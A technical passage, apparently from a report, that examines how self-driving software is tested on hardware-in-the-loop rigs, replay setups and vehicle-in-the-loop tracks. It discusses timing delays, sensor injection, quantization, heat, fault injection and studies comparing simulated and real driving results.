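### A racing controller on the bench

Late commands raise the same problem in the other direction. In *Vehicle Drift Emergence*, Zhao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a controller that learns to drive a slippery circuit faster from lap to lap, until the rear of the car begins to slide through the corners. A real-time computer simulated a 3.2-kilogram car in steps of 5 milliseconds. The controller ran on a separate Windows computer and sent a new command every 50 milliseconds.

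Each command took effect exactly one period, or 50 milliseconds, after the real-time computer had measured the car's state. A command computed in 30 milliseconds therefore took effect at the same time as one computed in 45, which makes the car's behaviour easier to repeat. The controller typically needed 31 milliseconds, but its slowest cycle took 70. If a command didn't arrive in time, the real-time computer kept the previous one, which happened in 62 of 6,315 cycles, or about 1 percent. The vehicle model never used more than 0.2 of the 5 milliseconds allotted to it.

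Zhao and colleagues compared this run with a desktop simulation that used the same vehicle model and the same one-period delay. In both, lap 10 was the first on which the car held a slide for at least 0.3 seconds. The longest slide on that lap lasted 0.35 seconds on the rig and 0.30 on the desktop, a difference of one control period. On lap 12, the longest slide lasted 0.60 seconds in both.

The match between the two runs is good evidence that real network traffic and a few missed deadlines did not disrupt this controller. It does not show whether a real car would slide the same way, because both runs used the same model of the car and its tyres. The setup also avoided the hardest part of testing a self-driving computer, generating images for it, because the controller received only a few numbers describing the car's motion. The rig used a Windows computer rather than the hardware a car would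 carry.

### Giving up real time

Some developers keep the real computer but drop the strict deadlines, so their rigs need no special real-time machines. In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Autonomous Driving Simulation Without Real-Time Constraints*, Brogle, Zhang and colleagues (2019) connected the CARLA simulator to the same type of computer they used in their self-driving Formula SAE car, a small racing car built by students. They checked the simulated sensors and the virtual car's motion against the physical car. According to Liu and colleagues, Brogle's team also found that neither the simulation nor the car needed guaranteed deadlines to operate.

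That finding fits software that tolerates occasional delays, but the approach makes a test's timing results less reliable. If an overloaded simulator runs its virtual world at half speed, a decision that takes the driving computer 150 milliseconds takes up only 75 milliseconds of simulated time. At 20 m/s, the simulated car therefore brakes 1.5 metres earlier than a real one would. If the virtual world keeps pace on average but runs unevenly, the simulated car can brake either earlier or later than a real one.

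This kind of rig can still show that a program does not fit into the computer's memory, or that a neural network gives different results on the car's processor. If the simulation runs close to real time, engineers can also use the rig as Brogle and colleagues intended, to check whether the computer has roughly enough computing power.

### The rig's own delay

Even a rig that meets every deadline adds some delay. A real camera also needs time to collect light and send its picture. The test is fair if the rig's pictures are as old as a real camera's when they reach the computer. The table uses assumed values for both delays.

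| Stage | Real camera | Rig |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting light, or drawing the scene | 10 ms | 25 ms |
| Sending the picture to the driving computer | 15 ms | 20 ms |
| Age of the picture on arrival | 25 ms | 45 ms |

The rig's picture is 20 milliseconds too old, and a car at 20 m/s travels 0.4 metres in that time. In the earlier braking example, a real car that takes the full 0.33 seconds allowed stops just short of the lorry, but on this rig the same car hits it at √(2 × 6 × 0.4) ≈ 2.2 m/s, or 8 km/h. The test is harsher than reality, so engineers might look for a software fault that doesn't exist.

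A rig can also be too fast. If it needed only 15 milliseconds in total to deliver a picture, the driving computer would get its pictures 10 milliseconds earlier than in the car, and a program that is slightly too slow could pass. The interface unit can easily correct this by holding each picture until a real camera would have delivered it.

For a rig that is too slow, engineers can add graphics processors or simplify the scene. They can also let the simulator work ahead. Instead of drawing the world as it is now, the simulator calculates where everything will be 20 milliseconds later and draws that. If the car unexpectedly starts to brake at 6 m/s² during this interval, the predicted position is wrong by

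½ × 6 × 0.02² = 0.0012 m

or about a millimetre, compared with 0.4 metres without the prediction. The simulator also controls the pedestrians and other cars, so it can calculate most of their next movements in advance. Only their reactions to the tested car's latest command come late.

How far ahead the rig should predict depends on how old its data will be. *Computer-Implemented Method for Low-Latency Generation and Input of Sensor Data* (2022), a US patent application, describes a method that links each calculated state of the virtual surroundings to the time when it becomes available for further processing.

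The method works only over short intervals, because the error grows with the square of their length. Over 533 milliseconds, the length of one chunk from the four-camera OmniDreams model, the same braking would put the car 0.85 metres from its predicted position. Models that generate video half a second at a time are therefore poorly suited to closed-loop HIL tests, even if they produce images fast enough.

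A cruder fix is to shorten another delay in the loop. If the vehicle model gives the brakes 100 milliseconds to build up pressure, engineers could reduce this to 80 to make up for a camera image that arrives 20 milliseconds late. The total delay is then right, but the car's motion sensors register the braking 20 milliseconds too early, which could cause errors in software that compares their readings with the camera images.

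### Sensor injection and sensor stimulation

The rigs described so far use sensor injection, feeding data into the driving computer in place of a real sensor's signal. The alternative, called stimulation, is to keep the real sensor and give it something to sense. For a camera, engineers put a screen in front of the lens, usually inside a dark box.

For a radar, they use an echo generator. It receives the radar's own waves, waits, and sends them back as if they had bounced off an object. Waves that reach an object 40 metres away and return travel 80 metres, which takes about 0.27 microseconds, so the generator has to imitate that delay. If the object is approaching at 20 m/s, the generator also has to raise the frequency by

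2 × 20 / (3 × 10⁸) × 77 × 10⁹ ≈ 10,000 Hz

for a typical car radar that transmits at 77 gigahertz. The radar measures this shift and calculates the speed from it.

Stimulation includes the lens, image chip and antennas in the test, and engineers can use it on a sealed sensor whose data format they do not know. However, the screen in front of a camera is flat and far dimmer than a low sun. It is also much closer than the road the camera is focused on, so the rig may need an extra lens. Each additional camera needs its own screen.

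dSPACE argues that several camera boxes and radar benches can exceed what a project can afford, and that the rig has to synchronise them all precisely. The company sells interface units for injection, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the effort clearly grows with the number of sensors. Its own unit sorts the data from the rendering computer by sensor and feeds it in behind each sensor's front end at matching times.

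The two methods also differ in timing. An injection rig replaces the camera, so it can use the 25 milliseconds the camera would have needed. With a screen, the real camera still takes 25 milliseconds, and drawing and displaying the picture add to the delay. If drawing takes 25 milliseconds and displaying takes 17, the picture is 42 milliseconds too old instead of 20, and the simulator has to predict about twice as far ahead. The camera may also record the screen while it is changing and capture parts of two pictures at once.

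Injection is therefore the more practical choice for closed-loop tests with many cameras, while stimulation suits tests of a single sensor. But an injection rig depends on how well the simulator imitates the parts it replaces. If a real lens scatters light from oncoming headlamps and the sensor model does not, the driving software gets a clearer view than it would on the road.

### Rigs that replay recordings

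A rig can also send recorded sensor data to the driving computer. dSPACE offers this on the same equipment as its closed-loop tests and recommends it mainly for perception software. Engineers compare the objects the software detects with a list of the correct ones. The images are real, so the test avoids the flaws of synthetic ones.

Such a test is open-loop, which makes the rig simpler. The rig does not have to render images, and because the driving computer's commands do not affect the sensor data, an image can arrive 20 milliseconds late as long as the data from the other sensors is equally late. Preparing the recordings takes more work. Seiger and Sievers point out that engineers have to store huge amounts of data and label it partly by hand, and that a new set of sensors requires new test drives.

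In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues explain that the choice between replay and closed-loop simulation depends on what engineers want to find out. Replay is enough to show whether a car brakes hard for no reason, because the unwanted braking command is the evidence. They estimate that replay is orders of magnitude cheaper than closed-loop simulation. Engineers need a closed loop to find out whether a car turns safely across oncoming traffic, because the car's movements affect what the other drivers do.

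Even replay takes a long time on real hardware. Topan and colleagues give an example target of at most one false emergency braking at high speed in 10,000 hours. Playing 10,000 hours of recordings to one driving computer at normal speed takes almost 14 months, so engineers need many computers or must do part of the work on ordinary servers.

### NVIDIA's DRIVE Constellation

NVIDIA built DRIVE Constellation, a data-centre product for both closed-loop tests and replay. NVIDIA (2018) announced it as a pair of linked servers. The first runs DRIVE Sim, which simulates the car's surroundings and generates the sensor data. The second contains DRIVE Pegasus, the company's driving computer at the time, which processes the data and sends its commands back. The cycle repeats 30 times a second, but this rate does not determine how old each image is when it arrives.

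In its data sheet, NVIDIA (2019) calls the system bit-accurate because the second server contains the same computer and software as the car, so it should produce exactly the same numbers from the same input. The system can also replay recordings using the image-processing circuits that a car would use, which lets developers store only the raw data and save up to 85 percent of the storage space. NVIDIA adds that replay in software can run at two to three times driving speed.

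Closed-loop tests on the driving computer cannot run faster than real time, because the computer needs as long for each decision as it would on the road. Covering more distance in the same time therefore requires more machines. When the system went on sale in 2019, Greenstein, in *The Test Fleet of the Future Is Virtual*, estimated for NVIDIA that 3,000 units could drive more than a billion miles a year. Each unit would have to cover about 333,000 miles, an average of 38 miles (61 kilometres) an hour day and night. The estimate is plausible for a fleet that runs continuously, but it leaves no time for failed runs or slow city traffic.

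NVIDIA has since shifted its emphasis to other simulation tools. In its 2025 safety report, it still lists Constellation as its tool for HIL simulation, but describes its main simulation platform as Omniverse software on OVX servers. NVIDIA's developer page *Autonomous Vehicle* presents NuRec, AlpaSim and the Cosmos video models for simulation. Topan and colleagues treat HIL as one option among several simulators, for cases where correct behaviour depends on the production car's hardware.

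## What the real driving computer reveals

A program that drives well on a server can fail on the car's computer, even if its code has not changed. The car's chip often works with lower-precision numbers, needs a different compiler and shares its memory among many programs. It also gets hot, and it has to start or wake up every day. Engineers need the hardware to look for many of the resulting faults, but they don't need a simulated road.

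### Shorter numbers and other compilers

Developers usually train a neural network with 16- or 32-bit numbers. For the car, they often convert it to 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster and with less power. Eight bits can represent only 256 values. If a network used an 8-bit number for the distance to the car ahead, from 0 to 200 metres, neighbouring values would be 0.78 metres apart. With the gap shrinking by 1 metre per second and the network running at 10 frames per second, the estimate would stay the same for seven or eight frames and then drop by 0.78 metres in a single frame. Software that calculates closing speed from successive frames would usually get 0 m/s and occasionally 7.8 m/s.

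Developers therefore often store the final outputs with more bits and shorten only the numbers inside the network. Rounding errors there tend to cancel out, but they are hard to trace when they don't. Engineers can also run the converted network on a server, which should reveal much of the changed behaviour that a practitioner described to Song and colleagues. This test does not cover the last step, in which a compiler translates the network into instructions for a particular chip.

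This last step failed for Comma.ai's engineers after they changed openpilot's driving model to take in 40 pairs of images instead of 8, covering the same two seconds. The checks during training found no problem, but when the engineers built the model for the Qualcomm graphics processor in their device, the compiler ran out of memory. A small change to the network fixed this, and the company concluded that compiling the model on the device during training would have caught the problem earlier.

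### Shared memory, competing programs and heat

A server's graphics card usually has its own memory, but in many car chips the graphics unit and the ordinary processor cores share one memory, so a program that copies images can slow down a neural network. Eight 8.3-megapixel cameras, at 30 frames a second and 12 bits per pixel, produce about 3 gigabytes a second, and every program that reads or writes all the images moves that amount again. Memory size matters too. Huang and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison ruled out NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super for their test van partly because the model needs more than 70 gigabytes and the van's graphics card has 48.

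Programs also compete for processor time. In the code of one openpilot test, a developer noted that the driving model's computing times rose when the planning program began using more of the processor, and asked why. The model runs on the graphics unit and the planner does not, so the two might not have affected each other on a server whose graphics unit has its own memory.

Heat also slows a computer's decisions, because a chip lowers its clock frequency when it reaches its temperature limit. The comma four, a device that runs openpilot, can get very hot in a car parked in the sun. Until April 2026, openpilot would not start driving if the device was above 75 °C. Comma.ai then raised this threshold to 85 °C and the chip's slowdown temperature from 95 °C to 105 °C.

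To check the new settings, engineers heated a device to 84 °C and then started openpilot. The processor and graphics unit briefly reached 96 °C, then settled at about 68 °C once the fan sped up. The peak was just above the old limit, so with the old setting the chip could have slowed down at the start of the drive. An air-conditioned data centre will never reproduce this, and a HIL rig will do so only if engineers heat the computer on purpose.

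### Waking up and starting

Most simulated tests begin with software already running, but a car's computer has to sleep and wake up. In 2021, Tesla sent some cars a software update and the next morning received reports of false collision warnings and false emergency braking. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846*, which Tesla had to file with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, traces the fault to a "sleep" state and a break in communication between two chips. The neural networks that process video on one of the chips then ran less consistently than expected. They could assign negative speeds to other vehicles, which made the car warn its driver or brake.

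Fox Business' *Tesla 'software communication error' prompts recall of nearly 12,000 US vehicles* reports that Tesla cancelled the update, temporarily disabled both functions in the affected cars and later released a corrected version. A SIL test on a server would have had neither the second chip nor the sleep state. A HIL rig could have revealed the fault, but only if engineers had put the computer to sleep, woken it and then simulated a drive among other vehicles.

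Another fault damaged the computer itself. Tesla's *Important Safety Recall* (2025), a letter to owners, explains that a reverse current could short-circuit the car computer's board when the vehicle powered up, and the rear-view camera image could then disappear. NHTSA lists 239,382 potentially affected vehicles. According to The Business Standard's *Tesla recalls about 239,000 vehicles over rear-view camera issue*, the company began to investigate after noticing that it was replacing more computers. It found that certain combinations of software and hardware, along with cold, could increase the current. A test rig that had only one version of the board, sat in a heated room and was always powered on would probably never have produced the fault.

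### Openpilot's tests on its own devices

Comma.ai tests openpilot on the devices it sells. According to the *openpilot Documentation*, the company has an internal hardware test suite that builds and checks the individual programs, and a closet where ten devices continuously replay recorded routes. The company calls the suite hardware-in-the-loop, but the replay in the closet is open-loop, so it mainly shows whether the devices keep up with real data.

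One of the tests on the device runs the whole system for a few minutes and then checks a one-minute log. The table lists some limits from a published version of this test.

| Measurement | Limit |
|---|---|
| Average computing time of the driving model | 36 ms |
| Slowest run of the driving model | 50 ms |
| Total processor use | 2.5 of 8 cores |
| Change in memory use during the test | 3 percentage points |
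| Programs that may use the graphics unit | 4, listed by name |

The limit of 50 milliseconds equals the time between two camera frames. Each program also has a processor budget, and the test fails if the program uses much more or much less than that. The main control program, for example, should use 46 percent of one core and passes between about 30 and 53 percent. A program that suddenly uses far less processor time may have stopped doing part of its work.

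A one-minute run contains 1,200 camera frames, so if the model is late once in 10,000 frames, a single run has about an 11 percent chance of catching the delay. Comma.ai repeats its device tests for every change to the code, which improves the odds, but a test that fails once in nine runs can easily look like a fluke.

### Crowded scenes and lost frames

In a closed loop, engineers can also see how a slow or faulty computer affects the car. *ADDT* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the rig that *FaultGene* later used, in which CARLA sends camera images over Ethernet to an NVIDIA Jetson running modular driving software.

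Yu and colleagues added more and more objects to the scene and measured how long the software took. Above 40 objects per frame, it consistently took more than 100 milliseconds, the common target for one decision. The same program on the same chip would have met the target on a quiet road. The timings closely matched those from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, where the two could be compared. But the recordings had too little data for the most crowded scenes, so the result at 40 objects comes only from simulated scenes. The figures are averages, and individual frames may take more than 100 milliseconds with fewer objects.

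The researchers also made the software lose camera frames by giving the images late time stamps. A drive counted as a success if the car stayed in its lane and hit nothing.

| Share of frames lost | Sharp turn | Following a car | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 99.6% | 97.1% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 96.3% | 97.9% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 88.8% | 94.2% | 54.6% |

The percentages are consistent with 240 drives per entry. With that many drives, chance could move the lowest figure by about 6 points either way, far less than the gap between overtaking and following. Yu and colleagues attribute this gap to the quick reactions that overtaking requires.

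Delay alone is unlikely to explain it. At 10 frames a second, losing one frame in ten makes the images only about 11 milliseconds older on average. The perception software may have lost track of the other car when a frame was missing, so the planner treated the space it occupied as free. The models that Huang and colleagues tested with frozen images drove almost normally, even though some freezes lasted much longer than a tenth of a second. The ADDT figures therefore describe how one program handles missing frames, and other software may handle them better.

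In another test, Yu and colleagues changed the software's record of where each camera points by 2 to 10 degrees. Errors in object positions grew with the shift and with the objects' distance. If a camera points 2 degrees to the side of where the software assumes, a car 50 metres ahead appears 1.7 metres out of place, about half the width of a lane.

Engineers could run the tests with lost frames and shifted cameras on a server, because both faults are changes to the data. The Jetson matters mainly for the timing results. The Ethernet connection also bypasses the hardware that a driving computer uses to receive real camera signals, including the camera cable, the circuits that decode the signal and those that turn raw brightness values into a picture. These circuits affect the images the software receives. On openpilot's device, the driver-facing camera long produced worse images than the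 road-facing ones because engineers had not enabled some of the chip's processing steps. A rig that sends finished images over a network cannot show such a difference.

### Flipped bits

A computer stores each number as a row of bits, and a stray particle or an ageing circuit can flip one of them. The damage depends on which bit flips. If a 32-bit number holds a steering command of 0.5, a flip in its last bit changes the command by 0.00000006, and a flip in the sign bit turns it into −0.5. A flip in the highest bit of the exponent turns it into 1.7 × 10³⁸.

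Yu and colleagues caused such errors with two existing tools. LLFI adds instructions to a program for ordinary processor cores during compilation, and NVBitFI does something similar for programs on NVIDIA graphics processors. At a chosen point, the added instructions change a value the program has just calculated. The program continues with the wrong value as the virtual car drives, and the researchers see whether the car crashes or leaves its lane.

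One, three or five faults were put into the perception, planning or control software. Control faults had the worst effect. In sharp turns, 90.7 percent of drives succeeded with one control fault and 66.9 percent with five. Planning faults mattered more in overtaking than in the other manoeuvres.

Errors early in the chain have more chances to disappear than errors in the control software, whose output goes to the steering and brakes unchecked. If a flipped bit hides a car in one frame, the perception software will often find it again in the next, and the planner may not have changed its path in the meantime. But in one overtaking drive, the car ahead stayed undetected for three frames, the planner steered into the supposedly free space, and the tested car crashed.

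A single wrong command should do little harm in a real car, because the controller sends a new one 10 milliseconds later and the wheels cannot turn far in that time. Control faults are probably dangerous when they last. The rig uses a PID controller, a common type that keeps a running sum of past deviations, so a flipped bit in that sum distorts every later command until the sum recovers.

The experiments flip bits deliberately, so they cannot measure how often bits would flip on the road. Many production computers have memory that corrects single flipped bits, and run safety-critical code on two cores that compare their results. These protections would catch many of the faults before they affected the car's motion. The results are a good reason to protect the control software first, but they do not estimate crash risk. Because software injects the faults, the tests also do not cover a chip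 that freezes or loses power.

### Tests written by a language model

Preparing fault tests by hand takes time because engineers must choose the fault, its timing and its severity for each scenario. *FaultGene*, published in October 2026, uses a language model instead. The model takes a working scenario and a description of the fault, and writes a new test in Scenic, a programming language for driving scenes.

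To train the language model, the researchers ran early versions of its tests on the ADDT rig. A second model, which can interpret video, compared the resulting drives with drives that engineers had prepared by hand. The language model then corrected its tests, and the researchers trained it on the corrected tests for 600 combinations of scenario and fault. They kept 200 other combinations for the evaluation.

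Before training, 68 percent of the tests for the modular software compiled, and 81 percent of those ran to the end, so about 55 percent were usable. After training, about 89 percent were usable. The generated tests also revealed similar weaknesses in the software. Overtaking was still the manoeuvre most sensitive to lost frames, although the success rate with 10 percent of frames lost was 62.3 percent instead of 54.6 percent. Engineers could use such tests to find weak spots, but they should be careful with the exact percentages.

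*FaultGene* estimates that its model cuts preparation time 72-fold, assuming that an engineer needs 12 hours per type of fault and the model needs 10 minutes. The saving on a whole test campaign is much smaller, because the rig still has to run every test in real time. With 20 types of fault and 1,000 runs of 12 minutes each, including setup, the total falls from 440 to 203 hours, a factor of 2.2. With 10,000 runs, the factor is only 1.1. The estimate also leaves out the time spent on the hand-made drives that the researchers needed for training.

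Yu and colleagues similarly calculate that their rig is about 90 times as time-efficient as road testing. They assume that preparing a scenario with real vehicles takes three times as long as the test itself, that a rig runs 24 hours a day while a test driver works 8, and that ten rigs cost as much as one test car. Multiplying 3 by 3 by 10 gives 90. With one rig and one car, the same reasoning gives a factor of 9. The price comparison covers only hardware and doesn't account for how much each test reveals.

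*FaultGene* has another limitation, which matters more for hardware tests. Its model does not target timing failures when generating tests, and the researchers measure timing only afterwards. The tests may therefore miss the combination of a crowded scene and a busy processor that makes a real computer respond late.

### Latency on board a van

In a study published in November 2026, Huang and colleagues measured such effects in a full-size electric van. The van's computer and their laboratory computer both have an RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card. The comparison therefore shows how much everything around the graphics card matters, but not the effect of moving to a small car chip.

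The researchers timed 200 decisions of each model under several conditions. The table gives the median computing time in milliseconds.

| Model | Laboratory | Van, model alone | Van, all programs running | Van, display tools closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLA-W0 | 485 | 509 | 980 | 598 |
| ReCogDrive | 513 | 627 | 1,334 | 741 |
| WAM-Flow | 781 | 900 | 2,657 | 1,207 |
| DriveVA | 947 | 947 | 1,133 | 976 |
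| Alpamayo 1.5 | 959 | 1,337 | 4,531 | 2,014 |

Even with nothing else running, three of the five models were between 15 and 39 percent slower in the van than in the laboratory. With the van's usual programs running, ReCogDrive was slower than DriveVA, although it had needed little more than half of DriveVA's time in the laboratory. Most of the slowdown came from three display tools, which together with the compression of camera images took up most of the processor's time. Closing the tools sharply reduced the models' times.

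The van's controller follows the latest plan, and Huang and colleagues allowed 1.2 seconds for a new one. All five models met this deadline in the laboratory. With the display tools closed, WAM-Flow missed it by 7 milliseconds and Alpamayo 1.5 by 0.8 seconds. The researchers then measured the time from the exposure of the newest camera image to the finished plan. This includes the network's computation and everything before and after it, but not the van's response. They applied the deadline to the 95th percentile of this time. They also added two models with three camera views, LTF and Latent-WAM, to the comparison.

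| Model | Median computing time in the van | Image to plan, 95th percentile | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 0.05 s | 0.77 s | 5 of 5 |
| Latent-WAM | 0.11 s | 0.88 s | 5 of 5 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 0.56 s | 1.01 s | 4 of 5 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.74 s | 1.204 s | 0 of 5 |
| DriveVA | 1.03 s | 1.58 s | 0 of 5 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.62 s | 2.10 s | Not driven |

LTF's network accounted for less than a tenth of its delay, so a faster graphics card would hardly have helped. On drives with a human at the wheel, about 0.63 seconds passed before the last of its three images arrived, usually from a side camera. The images came from action cameras that the researchers had added to the van, and a production car's cameras would probably deliver them much sooner. For DriveVA, the steps outside the network, such as preparing the images and publishing the plan, took about 0.46 seconds. The program also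 accepted a new image only every half second, so its plans came 1.5 seconds apart.

DriveVA and ReCogDrive had the highest scores on the NAVSIM benchmark, 91.2 and 90.4 out of 100, but both missed the deadline. The test route was 143 metres long with one right turn, and the van drove it at up to 4 m/s. Neither model completed any of its trips. The researchers selected DriveVLA-W0, the best-scoring model that met the deadline. It completed four of its five trips. On the other, the safety driver took over in the turn because the van was leaving its lane. LTF scored much lower, 84.1, but completed all five.

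Among the five models driven, those that met the deadline succeeded and those that missed it failed, but this does not prove that lateness caused the failures. ReCogDrive missed the deadline by 4 milliseconds, which Huang and colleagues consider too little to explain its failures. DriveVA missed it by 0.38 seconds, but LTF completed its trips even when the researchers delayed its plans by a full second, making it slower than DriveVA. DriveVA may tolerate delay less well than LTF, or it may have driven badly on this route for other reasons.

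Five trips are also a small sample for accepting a model. Huang and colleagues required at least four successes, but a model that completes only 60 percent of its trips in the long run would pass that test about one time in three.

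## Tests with a real vehicle, and how well the setups agree

A HIL rig uses the real driving computer but simulates the car's response with equations. Vehicle-in-the-loop (VIL) testing replaces those equations with an actual car. Several research groups have run the same test in more than one setup, and their results show how well a pass in one predicts a pass in another.

### Giving a moving car a simulated world

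Autonomous Driving Lab's *Meet us at Vehicle Tech Week Europe 2026* describes a typical example from the University of Tartu. A Lexus RX450h drives on an empty closed course with all its driving software running on board. The streets, traffic and pedestrians it reacts to come from a copy of Tartu in the CARLA simulator.

In such a test, a measuring system tracks the real car's position and direction. Outdoors this is usually satellite positioning with a correction signal, and indoors it is often cameras that track reflective markers on the car. The simulator moves a virtual twin of the car to the same place on its map, computes what the twin's sensors would register and sends the result to the driving software. The software's commands go to the real car, which moves, and the cycle repeats.

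The simulator therefore doesn't have to model the tested car's tyres or the delay before its steering and brakes act. The camera images are still synthetic, so a neural network may respond to them differently than it would to real ones.

Mixed reality removes much of this weakness. The car uses its own sensors, and the simulator adds only the objects that would be dangerous or expensive to stage. For a camera, it renders a virtual pedestrian on a transparent background and lays it over the real picture. For a depth sensor, a program compares the real and virtual distances in every pixel and keeps the smaller one, since the nearer object hides whatever is behind it. A simple camera overlay doesn't compare distances, so it draws the pedestrian in front of a real parked van even if the pedestrian should be behind it, unless the simulator also has the van's position.

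### Position errors, delay and space

A constant error in the measured position does little harm when the whole world is virtual. If the system places the car 20 centimetres too far to the left, the driving software receives sensor data with the same offset and corrects for it. In mixed reality, the same error puts a virtual car 20 centimetres out of place on a real road.

An error in the measured heading matters in both. If the system reports a heading that is off by half a degree, the driving software lines up the reported heading with the virtual lane, and the real car travels at half a degree to the lane. The car drifts sideways as it did in the earlier lane-keeping example, where the flaw was in the driving software, so engineers may blame the software for a measurement error.

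Noise in the measured position also causes velocity errors. If the position jumps by 5 centimetres between two frames taken 50 milliseconds apart, a parked virtual car seems to move at 1 m/s.

Measuring the car's position, rendering the scene and sending the data all take time, and the simulator cannot pause because the real car keeps rolling. In mixed reality, the delay also misaligns virtual objects with the camera image. If the car is turning at 20 degrees per second and the simulator draws a pedestrian using the car's position and heading from 50 milliseconds before the camera image, the pedestrian appears one degree to the side. At 50 metres, that is almost 0.9 metres. Engineers can delay the camera image until the virtual pedestrian is ready, but then the driving software reacts later than it would on the road.

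A moving car also needs free track. Accelerating to 20 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 100 metres, five seconds at that speed take another 100, and braking at 6 m/s² takes 33, for a total of 233 metres before any safety margin. The same test at 30 m/s takes 450 metres. A virtual street with several turns has to fit into the free area as well, so many motorway and city scenarios are impractical on a small site.

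### One small car in four setups

The most complete comparison of setups used a car small enough to drive indoors. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran the same driving tasks in SIL, VIL, mixed reality and fully real-world tests. The reality gap is the difference between how a system behaves in a test setup and how it behaves in a real car.

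The car had a front camera and a depth sensor with a range of 5 metres. Four motion-capture cameras measured its position 100 times a second, with an error below a millimetre. In all four setups the driving software ran on a workstation, so the study compares worlds and vehicles but does not test the driving computer.

| Setup | Sensor data | Car's motion | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
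| VIL | Simulated | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real, with virtual objects added | Real | Simulated |
| Real driving | Real | Real | Real |

The researchers tested two driving systems. One was an end-to-end network that steers from camera images, which they trained on 50 laps by a real car in one of their rooms. The other was a modular system that finds obstacles as clusters of points in the depth data, plans a path around them and follows it. It took the car's position from the motion-capture system.

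The easy course had two obstacles on straight sections. The hard course, in the same room, had one obstacle in a bend and another just after it. The third course was in a different room, which was not in the network's training data. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the track. The table gives the number of failed runs.

| Driving system and course | Real | Mixed reality | VIL | SIL |
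|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

SIL testing predicted failures that did not happen on the real track and missed others that did. The end-to-end network drove the real hard course without a fault but left the track in every simulated run, probably because the simulated images looked unlike its training images. In the new room, it left the real track every time but never left the simulated one. The researchers suspect that this failure did not appear in simulation because the simulator's visuals did not change with the surroundings.

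SIL overestimated the modular system's performance. When the researchers bypassed the depth sensor and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs on the hard course. Its earlier failures had therefore come from perception, and they did not appear in SIL because the simulated depth data was too clean.

Some of these differences are based on few runs. If SIL and reality had the same failure rate for the modular system on the hard course, a split as uneven as four failures to none would occur about 8 percent of the time. For the three runs in the new room, the figure is 10 percent. The end-to-end network's five-to-none split is much harder to explain by chance, since it would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The VIL result of 2 failures in 8 runs is consistent with a failure rate equal to the real-world one, but also with one close to zero.

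Mixed reality matched the real result in all six rows, partly because only the obstacles were virtual. In the new room, the network left the track without hitting anything, and the camera filmed the same real room in both setups. Such a test needs a real place that resembles the one of interest, so it cannot show how a car would behave in a city that exists only in the simulator.

### Measured differences in motion and images

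The same study measured the car's motion separately by sending identical commands to the real and the simulated car. The real car's steering was uneven, as cheap steering often is, so it drove a circle with a radius of 1.79 metres when turning left and 1.14 metres when turning right. The simulated car's radius was 0.98 metres in both directions. When both cars followed a path with sharp corners, the simulated one strayed up to 38 centimetres from the real car's track.

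The VIL car strayed only about a centimetre, as expected, since it was the same physical car. In braking, however, VIL was further from reality than SIL. The real car needed 18 centimetres to stop, the simulated car 16 and the VIL car 23. At the approach speed of 0.43 m/s, a car covers the extra 5 centimetres in about 0.12 seconds, and delay in the VIL loop may account for some of the difference.

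The researchers compared images using structural similarity, a score based on brightness, contrast and pattern that reaches 1 for identical pictures. Fully simulated pictures of the obstacle scenes scored 0.21 against the real ones, and mixed-reality pictures scored 0.93. The average depth error fell from about 11 centimetres to 4.

Virtual obstacles sometimes appeared in the wrong place. For a single obstacle in the centre of the picture, 1.2 metres away, the outlines of the virtual and real obstacles overlapped by 90 percent of the area they covered together. For two obstacles near the edges at 1.6 metres, the overlap was only 29 percent, probably because the simulator did not reproduce the lens distortion. Mixed reality was therefore least accurate where objects entering from the side would first appear.

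### A full-size car on rollers

A larger car needs more room to drive, but it can be tested on rollers instead of a track. In *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities*, Beck, Huff and Chakraborty (2024) put a Toyota RAV4 on a dynamometer, a test bench on which a car's wheels turn against a braked roller. A device let the front wheels steer. The driving software, openpilot, ran on a laptop and received its images from CARLA, which ran on the same laptop.

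The car stood still, so the simulator had to work out its path from the measured wheel speeds and steering angle. Every 10 milliseconds it changed the twin's heading at a rate of about

*v* × tan(*δ*) / *L*

where *v* is the speed, *δ* the angle of the front wheels and *L* the distance between the axles, 2.69 metres for this car. At 13.4 m/s (48 km/h) with the wheels turned by one degree, the twin turns at 5 degrees per second. The formula assumes that the tyres never slip sideways. The engine, the brakes and the steering motor are real on such a bench, but the cornering forces are missing.

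In the stopping test, the car accelerated towards 48 km/h and had to stop for a stationary vehicle 125 metres from its starting point. The researchers varied the weather, light and type of vehicle ahead, and ran each of nine combinations five times on the bench and five times in SIL. Many of the 45 bench runs ended in a collision or a near miss, but the SIL runs showed almost no sign of danger. CARLA's simulated car responded to commands more sharply than the Toyota did, so it braked in time.

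The result is a reason not to rely on an untuned vehicle model. The SIL car had the weight and steering ratio of the Toyota but the wheelbase of a Tesla Model Y, and a model fitted to measurements of the Toyota might have shown the collisions too. The collisions are also weak evidence of how openpilot behaves on the road, because the researchers had switched off the radar, which openpilot normally uses on this car, and did not compare the results with road driving.

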